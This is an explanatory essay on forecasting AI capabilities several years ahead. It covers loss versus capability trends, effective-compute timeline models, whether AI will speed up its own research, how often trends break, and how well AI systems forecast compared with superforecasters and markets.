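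But loss and measured capability have often moved separately. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that in the middle of that period, growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, sped up by 90%. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes this gap largely to reinforcement learning.

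In 2026, by contrast, loss began to fall quickly while the capability indexes stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use a longer output. Someone who had used loss to predict when the index would change would have missed the acceleration of 2024 and expected another in 2026 that hasn't yet appeared.

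Loss and capabilities are linked. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open-weight models (those with downloadable weights). Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models, with a 95% range of 35 to 75%. Lower loss could therefore explain about half of the progress in AI capabilities, if closed models behave the same way.

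The fast fall may also be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research arriving at once. If so, the company was catching up, and the fall should slow once the backlog is used up. Mowshowitz also says the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it. Nine months of data from one company is too little to treat 0.156 a year as a trend.

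### How models turn inputs into dates

Models that forecast AI from its inputs usually multiply computing power by the efficiency of algorithms to get "effective compute". They estimate how much effective compute an ability needs and how fast effective compute is growing, then calculate when it will reach that amount.

The best-known early example is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), which estimated when AI would transform the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra used biological comparisons, or "anchors", to estimate how much computation this would take. The lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, perhaps 10²⁴ calculations. The highest was the computation performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, perhaps 10⁴¹. Those in between were based on how much training a neural network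 as large as the brain might need. Cotra weighted the anchors, projected how spending, chip prices and algorithms would change, and estimated an even chance of such AI by about 2050.

Two years later Cotra moved the date to about 2040, partly because AI that could automate research seemed enough to transform the economy and might need less training. In the 2020 report, Cotra had also assumed that algorithms would take two to three years to double in efficiency, whereas a sixfold yearly gain means doubling about every five months.

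The table shows how much such assumptions matter. It gives the number of years until effective compute has grown by a required amount.

| Growth needed | Computing 4×, algorithms 6× a year | Computing 4×, algorithms 2× a year | Computing flat, algorithms 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Million-fold | 4.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Billion-fold | 6.5 | 10.0 | 11.6 |

A thousandfold error in the estimated compute requirement shifts the forecast date by only two to four years. Estimates based on biology can be off by much more. Cotra's lowest and highest biological anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude, a gap that effective compute would take 12 years to cover if it grew 24-fold a year, and 36 years if it grew threefold.

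The AI Futures Model, from the group behind *AI 2027*, uses METR's time horizons instead of biology. It forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", a system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The builders choose a time horizon that such a system would need, then use the trend to estimate the corresponding effective compute.

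In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. He had shortened the estimated doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the required horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. In a plain extrapolation from a two-hour horizon, those changes would shorten the wait from 64 months to 40. The faster doubling accounts for about 17 of those 24 months, and the lower requirement for the rest.

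In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the builders acknowledge that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up software engineers, and they prefer the second. It tracks the speed-up minus one, so going from 1.5 times to twice normal speed counts as a doubling. Their dates hardly changed in August, but in November they moved a harder milestone, AI that surpasses the best human researchers, to 2027.

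The forecasts moved by more than a year in 2026. The stated reasons were mostly about what AI could do or how much it was helping researchers, and news about chips and power played little part. This kind of model is closer to trend extrapolation than its structure suggests.

Simplifying the same model can also change its forecast. METR's *Notes* describes a version by Thomas Kwa with only eight parameters, which in February 2026 predicted that 99% of AI research and development would be automated in about 2032.

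*GATE* (2025), by Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, describes Epoch AI's model of the whole economy. In the model, more effective compute lets AI take over more tasks, which raises output, and part of that output pays for more chips. GATE also calculates how much society should invest, and with its standard settings that amount was far above what companies were spending. This makes it more useful for exploring how investment, automation and growth affect each other than for predicting when AI will gain a particular ability.

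### Will AI speed up its own development?

Every date above depends on how much AI accelerates AI research. If computing power stays fixed, the outcome depends on what Davidson calls r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Suppose AI does all the research, and its output rises in proportion to its efficiency. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each takes longer. When the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, take this long:

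| r | Years for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 1.25 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1.7 |

Estimating r is difficult, partly because companies have been increasing computing power while improving their algorithms. In another of Davidson's made-up examples, a company trains a model in 2026 with three times the computing power it used in 2025. Its old algorithms would have needed 3.3 times the 2026 computing power to match the result. At the 2025 scale, the new algorithms would have given only a 2.5-fold gain, which is the relevant figure when computing power is fixed. Davidson thinks the correction is small enough not to rule out an explosion. It could still be decisive near the threshold. If research inputs had tripled over the year, r would be 1.10 using the first figure and 0.83 using the second, and ten doublings would take about four years and about ten years, respectively.

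The most direct evidence of feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress doubled. Lifland and colleagues note that METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible readings.

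*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning, rather than AI assistance, may explain Anthropic's recent speed-up. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. AI assistance is a less convincing explanation because OpenAI's speed-up came before coding agents were very useful. Both companies may have had a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, at different times, which would make the recent speed-up a poor basis for expecting further ones.

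Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects the feedback to be strong. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel argues mainly by analogy with mathematics, where AI went from failing at school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. It did this by persisting and connecting ideas from different fields, on problems with checkable answers. Patel thinks AI research suits these strengths even better, because companies care whether a method works and don't need a new theory to explain it.

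*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses Cindy Wu's objection that most of the work lies in finding a measure worth improving. Patel replies that loss on unseen text is such a measure, and that better training data has come mainly from filtering and synthetic text, which need no expertise outside machine learning. The second point is persuasive, but the first is weaker because the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed during some of the company's fastest progress.

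Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives a 10 to 20% chance that, within three years, AI will set off a feedback loop that continues through many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of chips. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such a loop above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both accept that the loop could happen soon, and the gap of more than a decade between their central dates comes mostly from their disagreement about how likely it is.

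Slow steps, such as long experiments or human decisions, can hold up research even when AI is very fast. If AI does four fifths of the work ten times as fast and the rest continues at the old pace, research as a whole goes 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only five times as fast. The feedback can continue only if AI takes over the remaining fifth too, or companies find ways to do without it.

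### When people set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change will determine how fast the effects arrive. If they are right, an accurate forecast of chips or even capabilities could still lead to the wrong date for changes in jobs or output.

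Programming may already be an example. The same AI Forecast Ledger page quotes an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human reviewers could not keep up. AI might later take over much of the reviewing, so the study is better evidence about the next year or two than about 2032.

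## How should one forecast an AI capability two to ten years away?

A sensible forecast starts from the current trend, explicitly allows for the chance that the trend will break, and gives a range instead of a single date. Several years ahead, the chance of a break can matter more than anything else, and nobody has enough data to estimate it well.

### How far does the comparison with weather go?

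Weather forecasters have equations for how air moves, a climate that changes slowly, and decades of past dates on which to test a method. AI forecasters have had time to test only two non-overlapping five-year forecasts since deep learning took over image recognition in 2012. Measures of AI capability also keep changing, as METR's did when its tasks became too easy for models.

People also react to AI forecasts. Moore's law has informed research roadmaps and funding decisions, according to *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The forecast may therefore have helped to bring about the progress it predicted. A forecast of dangerous AI could have the opposite effect if it led governments to restrict the technology. AI systems also increasingly help to develop their successors, which has no counterpart in weather.

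Of the weather methods, learned weights transfer worst to AI forecasting. Probabilistic bias correction, which won two seasons of the weather contest, needs years of past results to learn how much weight to give each source. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) similarly used past results to set how much a language model should adjust an existing forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best language model's error was 25% higher than that of the existing forecasts, but combining the two with learned weights reduced the existing forecasts' error by 3.35%. However, the study had 4,974 resolved questions. Twenty consecutive five-year AI forecasts would take a century to resolve and would still give only a rough estimate of a single weight.

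An average score over many benchmarks is easier to forecast than the month in which a model passes one of them, because some of the luck on individual tests cancels out. A forecaster can combine several methods without knowing their track records by weighting them equally. It also helps to say which forecasts deserve more confidence, such as those of computing capacity already under construction.

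Correcting for known biases also works, but only to the extent that the evidence supports the correction. Past forecasts of AI benchmarks were mostly too low, which is a reason to raise new forecasts somewhat. But those misses largely reflect a single surprise, and a forecaster who corrected for all of it would be assuming another surprise of the same size in the next few years.

### What if the trend breaks?

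The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any particular capability. Suppose the current trend implies a 90% chance that AI will gain some ability within five years, while a base rate gives 10%. Trends like this one break at an average rate of k a year, so the chance that it holds for t years is:

w = exp(−kt)

If the trend breaks, the forecaster falls back on the base rate. The forecast is then:

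chance = w × (trend estimate) + (1 − w) × (base rate)

With k = 0.15, w is 0.47 after five years, so the forecast is 0.47 × 90% + 0.53 × 10%, or 48%. The table also includes forecasts for one year ahead, based on 20% from the trend and 2% from the base rate, and for ten years ahead, based on 99% and 19%.

| Breaks per year (k) | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
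| 0.05 | 19% | 72% | 68% |
| 0.15 | 17% | 48% | 37% |
| 0.30 | 15% | 28% | 23% |

The choice of k changes the forecast by only four percentage points at one year, but by 44 at five years. This is partly because the trend and the base rate are much closer together at one year. But even if they gave 90% and 10% at one year, as they do at five, the forecasts would range only from 69% to 86%.

Neither method provides an estimate of k, the rate at which trends break. Plain extrapolation sets k to zero, and the base rate leaves out the trend altogether. Two forecasters could agree on METR's data and on the base rate and still disagree by 44 points because one thinks such trends break every 20 years and the other every three.

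The table also shows a flaw in the formula. With k = 0.05, the chance falls from 72% within five years to 68% within ten, which is impossible because anything that happens within five years also happens within ten. The formula treats a break in year nine as if the trend had never held, though by then the trend would have produced most of its progress, and perhaps the capability itself. A better model would simulate the date of the break and keep the progress made before it, which would raise the longer-range figures most. The simple formula still shows how much the forecast depends on k, but its ten-year figures are too low.

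Breaks can also be accelerations. If half of them are, and the chance of the capability within five years is 95% when one occurs, the five-year forecasts become 82%, 70% and 61%. Frequent breaks now reduce the forecast much less, so the forecaster needs to know which way trends usually break as well as how often. When Ho and colleagues extended their own capability scale three years ahead at a constant rate, they warned that progress might slow, or that AI might speed up the research behind it.

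### How often do trends break?

The obvious way to estimate k is to collect past technology trends, count the breaks, and divide by the total years observed. If 40 trends, each followed for 20 years, had 12 breaks in total, k would be 12/800, or 0.015. The forecaster has to decide beforehand what counts as a break, such as a growth rate that halves or doubles and stays at the new level for two years. The collection also has to include technologies that stalled, like the 13 that Farmer and Lafond left out of their main test.

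The closest thing to such a count is a search by AI Impacts for sudden jumps in technological progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that 15 of the 38 trends it examined had at least one fairly sharp change in their growth rate. In 14 of those 15, a change coincided with a jump. For example, when high-temperature superconductors appeared in the 1980s, the record temperature jumped and then kept rising quickly. If this pattern is real, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards, though Grace describes it as a quick observation that needs checking.

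Large, clear jumps, each worth more than a century of earlier progress, occurred at a rate of about 0.001 per trend per year. Using that figure for k would give the trend a 99.5% chance of holding for five years. But a much smaller change would ruin an AI forecast. If the doubling time of METR's horizons went from 3.6 months to seven, a five-year forecast would lose about half its doublings. The search also looked for upward jumps, so the 0.001 leaves out slowdowns like the one in processor speed. But the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the figure overstates how often jumps occur in a typical technology.

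It is also unclear whether k should count breaks per year or per doubling. Many breaks happen because a technology reaches a physical or economic limit, and a faster trend reaches it sooner. METR's horizons would double about 17 times in five years, which would take a technology following Moore's law 33 years. If a trend following Moore's law has a 1% chance of breaking each year, and the risk comes with each doubling, the equivalent risk for METR's trend is about 6.7% a year. The five-year forecast in the example then falls from 86% to 67%.

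METR's own record is too short to estimate k, the yearly rate of trend breaks, precisely. It covers about seven years and contains one apparent break, the acceleration of 2024, so the simplest estimate of k is 1/7, or 0.14. With only one event, the 95% range for k runs from 0.004 to 0.80. In the example, that range gives five-year forecasts from 89% to 11%, which covers nearly the whole gap between the trend and the base rate.

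### Forecasting with an unknown break rate

A forecaster who can't choose between several values of k can average the forecasts those values produce. If 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30 are equally likely, the five-year forecast is 49%. Publishing the range of 28% to 72% as well helps readers see how much the forecast depends on the guess about k.

Watching the trend narrows this range slowly. If the trend holds for two more years, the probabilities of the three rates change from a third each to 41%, 34% and 25%. The lower rates become more likely, but the highest is far from ruled out.

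Forecasts of dates also need ranges. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, discusses a forecast that Kokotajlo made before the recent revisions, for AI at least as good as top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to after 2050. Someone told only the median would probably have assumed a much narrower range, such as 2029 to 2031.

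Some of the uncertainty comes from events that a forecaster can name, such as a chip shortage or a new law. Making the forecast conditional on these events makes it clearer. A forecaster might give a capability a 60% chance of arriving by 2031 if computing power keeps growing at its present rate and a 25% chance if growth stops. With an 80% chance that growth continues, the overall forecast is 53%. Someone who disagrees only about the supply of chips can keep the two conditional figures and change the 80%.

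Forecasts conditional on policy need more care. Governments may be most likely to restrict AI when it is advancing fast, so a capability could arrive earlier in worlds with restrictions even if the restrictions did not speed it up. A legislator wants to know what would happen if the government imposed a restriction, not what usually happens in worlds that have one.

A forecaster can also choose early signs to check a distant forecast against. Suppose the forecast gives a 48% chance that a capability will arrive within five years. Suppose also that a certain test result has an 80% chance of appearing by the end of next year if the capability is coming within five years, and a 40% chance if it isn't. The forecast then rises to 65% if the result appears and falls to 24% if it doesn't. Writing these figures down in advance makes it harder to explain away a disappointing result later.

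Several groups already score signs like these. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey that asked people to forecast AI progress over the following year, and the organisers have run another for 2026. The *AI 2027 Tracker* split the *AI 2027* scenario into 53 predictions. By April 2026 it counted 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. The rest were only beginning to appear or were not yet testable.

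Revising on a schedule also helps, because a forecaster who reconsiders only after an impressive new model will miss the evidence from six months without one. The AI Futures Project has published timeline updates roughly every quarter in 2026, and in the first it reminded readers that it had said it would update in both directions. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had expected slower progress than the project's scenario, three of the scenario's forecasters moved their dates later during 2025. Two of them moved their dates earlier again in early 2026.

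### Do sub-questions, conditions and scenarios improve accuracy?

Splitting a question into parts has improved short-range forecasts a little. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI system forecast 500 events, at most about ten weeks ahead. Another system then wrote three to five sub-questions for each event, researched them and forecast the answers. With this extra material, the Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The version with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of repeated resamples of the questions.

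All of the gain came from more realistic probabilities. The system became slightly worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. It also had additional research from the sub-questions, some of it two days newer, so the test does not show how much splitting the questions contributed.

At longer range, there is evidence that experts can find informative signs, but not yet that these signs make forecasts more accurate. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), researchers interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, about which earlier events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how far it would move their own forecast. A question scored well only if its answer had a reasonable chance of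 changing the forecast by a large amount.

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Even so, the best question in the comparison, about AI causing large-scale deaths, reached only about 6% of the maximum score. These figures are rough because they come from eight forecasters. They also measure how much the forecasters expect to change their minds, and nobody can check before 2030 whether they will or whether the changes will be right.

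Conditional forecasts are hard to test because they can't be scored unless the condition comes true. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) avoided this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which simulated civilisations compete. They saved a game, changed one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and let the altered game run. All nine AI models in the comparison made more accurate forecasts of the altered games, on average, when they knew about the change. The forecasts could still be poor. In a check on one model, the Brier score (lower is better) was about 0.17 when the stated change was a dummy and 0.36 when it was real.

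There is hardly any direct evidence on whether writing scenarios improves AI forecasts, and no one has compared forecasters who wrote them with similar forecasters who didn't. A scenario can bring up possibilities that a forecaster would have missed, and the tracker shows that others can score it afterwards. But a detailed scenario can also seem more likely than it is, because every step in it has to happen for it to come true.

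Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also make a forecast too low, because it covers only one route to the capability. If that route has a 33% chance of working and a second, independent route has the same chance, the chance that at least one works is 55%. People who split a forecast into steps need to ask what else could produce the same result.

### Can AI systems make these forecasts?

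AI systems have become good at forecasting events weeks or months ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench. In July 2026 the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, writes sub-questions, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the Institute has to adjust them statistically because the questions have changed since then.

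Trend extrapolation had a small success on the same test. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, an earlier post by the Institute, put the gap at 0.017 Brier points and found that models had improved by 0.015 points in a year. It projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. Parity seems to have come about four months early, well within that range. But the forecast looked only about a year ahead, when the chance of a break in the trend matters least.

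How impressive it is to match a reference forecast depends on the reference, as it does in weather forecasting. ForecastBench gives its entrants the current market price for questions that come from prediction markets. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, of the forecasters with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 had done worse than the price they were given, and none had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number of forecasters tested.

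*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight recent models on 287 questions as of 1 July 2026 and let them search only for material published before that date. The leading models matched the market on the 54 questions that had a market price. Over all the questions, the best model's squared error was about 31% lower than that of always answering 50%. On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than answering 50%. Their mistakes included trusting unofficial reports over newer official statements.

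In two studies, AI forecasts did worse relative to market prices as the deadline approached. In *TimeSeek* (2026), four of ten models beat the price soon after a market opened, the best with a skill of 0.17. Just before the market closed, every model's squared error was at least 70% larger than the market's. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the models' forecasts improved as the deadline approached, but the market's improved faster because traders reacted sooner to news.

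The price in a newly opened market is easier to beat because few people have traded in it, so this result does not show that models are especially good at long horizons. Tiwari and colleagues also found that language models corrected existing forecasts more when few people had taken part. Questions about AI in 2032 may also attract few traders, so a model could be useful there, but these studies do not test that. Good Judgment makes a similar point about ForecastBench, where the questions resolved so far are mostly short-range and rich in data.

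A modern AI model's five-year forecasts are hard to test. Its training data may include anything that happened before the data were collected, so a fair test can use only later events. By the time a 2026 model has a five-year record, it will be long out of date. By contrast, weather centres can test today's model on the weather of 2006, because the equations of motion don't contain a record of what happened.

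Simulated worlds avoid this problem. Lee and colleagues gave models a report on turn 60 of a Freeciv game and asked about the next 210 turns. The average Brier score of nine models was 0.205 at 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 and 0.264 at 210. At the two longer horizons, the models did worse than if they had always forecast 50%, which scores 0.25. They were also far too confident. In one analysis, about half of the civilisations' treasuries at the longest horizons ended up below the models' 10th-percentile forecasts, when only about 10% should have. Turns in a game do not correspond to years of AI progress, and most of the nine models date from 2025, but it is worth checking newer models for the same overconfidence at long range.

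Forecasts of scientific advances are closer to the problem. Wu and colleagues tested six models, the newest of them GPT-5.4, on advances published after each model's training data ended. When asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, the models were right 45 to 53% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. On 100 advances in AI, people were right 73% of the time, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right 52.5% of the time with the same evidence.

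All six models also tended to date advances too late, with median errors from 4 to 26 months. The record on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, rose from 79.6% in April 2026 to above 83% in May, earlier than any of the six had expected. Part of the lateness comes from how the researchers chose the questions. Every dated advance had happened by March 2026, so the set left out any that a model had expected in 2025 but that still hadn't happened. Subtracting the median error from a model's forecast for 2031 would therefore overcorrect.

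Averaging several runs and adjusting the probabilities statistically are two standard ways to improve forecasts made by AI systems. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) recommends both, but notes that the adjustment helps only when the first forecast is on the right side of 50%. Moving a forecast from 70% to 80%, for example, makes it worse if the event doesn't happen. For a five-year question about AI, a forecaster can use an AI system to gather evidence and criticise assumptions, but the system has no track record on such questions that would justify giving its probability extra weight.

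### Do robust plans matter more than better dates?

Some policy analysts think forecasting is the wrong place to put effort. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) recommend robust decision making. Planners simulate a proposed plan in many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it to cope with more of them. The resulting plan should do acceptably in a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best one for any of them.

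Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that when experts are sure to be surprised, advice based on predictions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. AI forecasters already risk losing trust this way. Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes without the events described in *AI 2027*.

The objection is right about many decisions. Suppose a government can spend $10 million now on a programme that would prevent $40 million of damage if a capability arrived within five years. The programme is worth its cost if the chance of arrival is above 25%. The forecasts in the illustrative example were 28%, 48% and 72%, all above that threshold, so the government should go ahead whichever value of k is right.

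If the programme would prevent only $20 million of damage, however, the chance must be above 50% for it to be worthwhile. That holds at k = 0.05 but not at 0.15 or 0.30, so a better estimate of k would settle the decision. Planners can work out the threshold before they commission a forecast to see whether a better estimate could change their decision.

Robust planning still requires probabilities. No budget can prepare equally well for AI that transforms the world next year and AI that does so in 2100, so planners must judge how likely each is. The method has also hardly been tried on AI. The LessWrong post *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* notes that probabilistic forecasts of AI have multiplied, but its author had not seen any computer modelling of this kind.

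In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He recommends that governments and universities prepare more for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because that is when the world would be least ready. But he also wants some people to keep working on projects that take years to pay off, such as training researchers or founding a new field. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much influence. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so the book would have about a four in five chance of coming out soon enough to matter.
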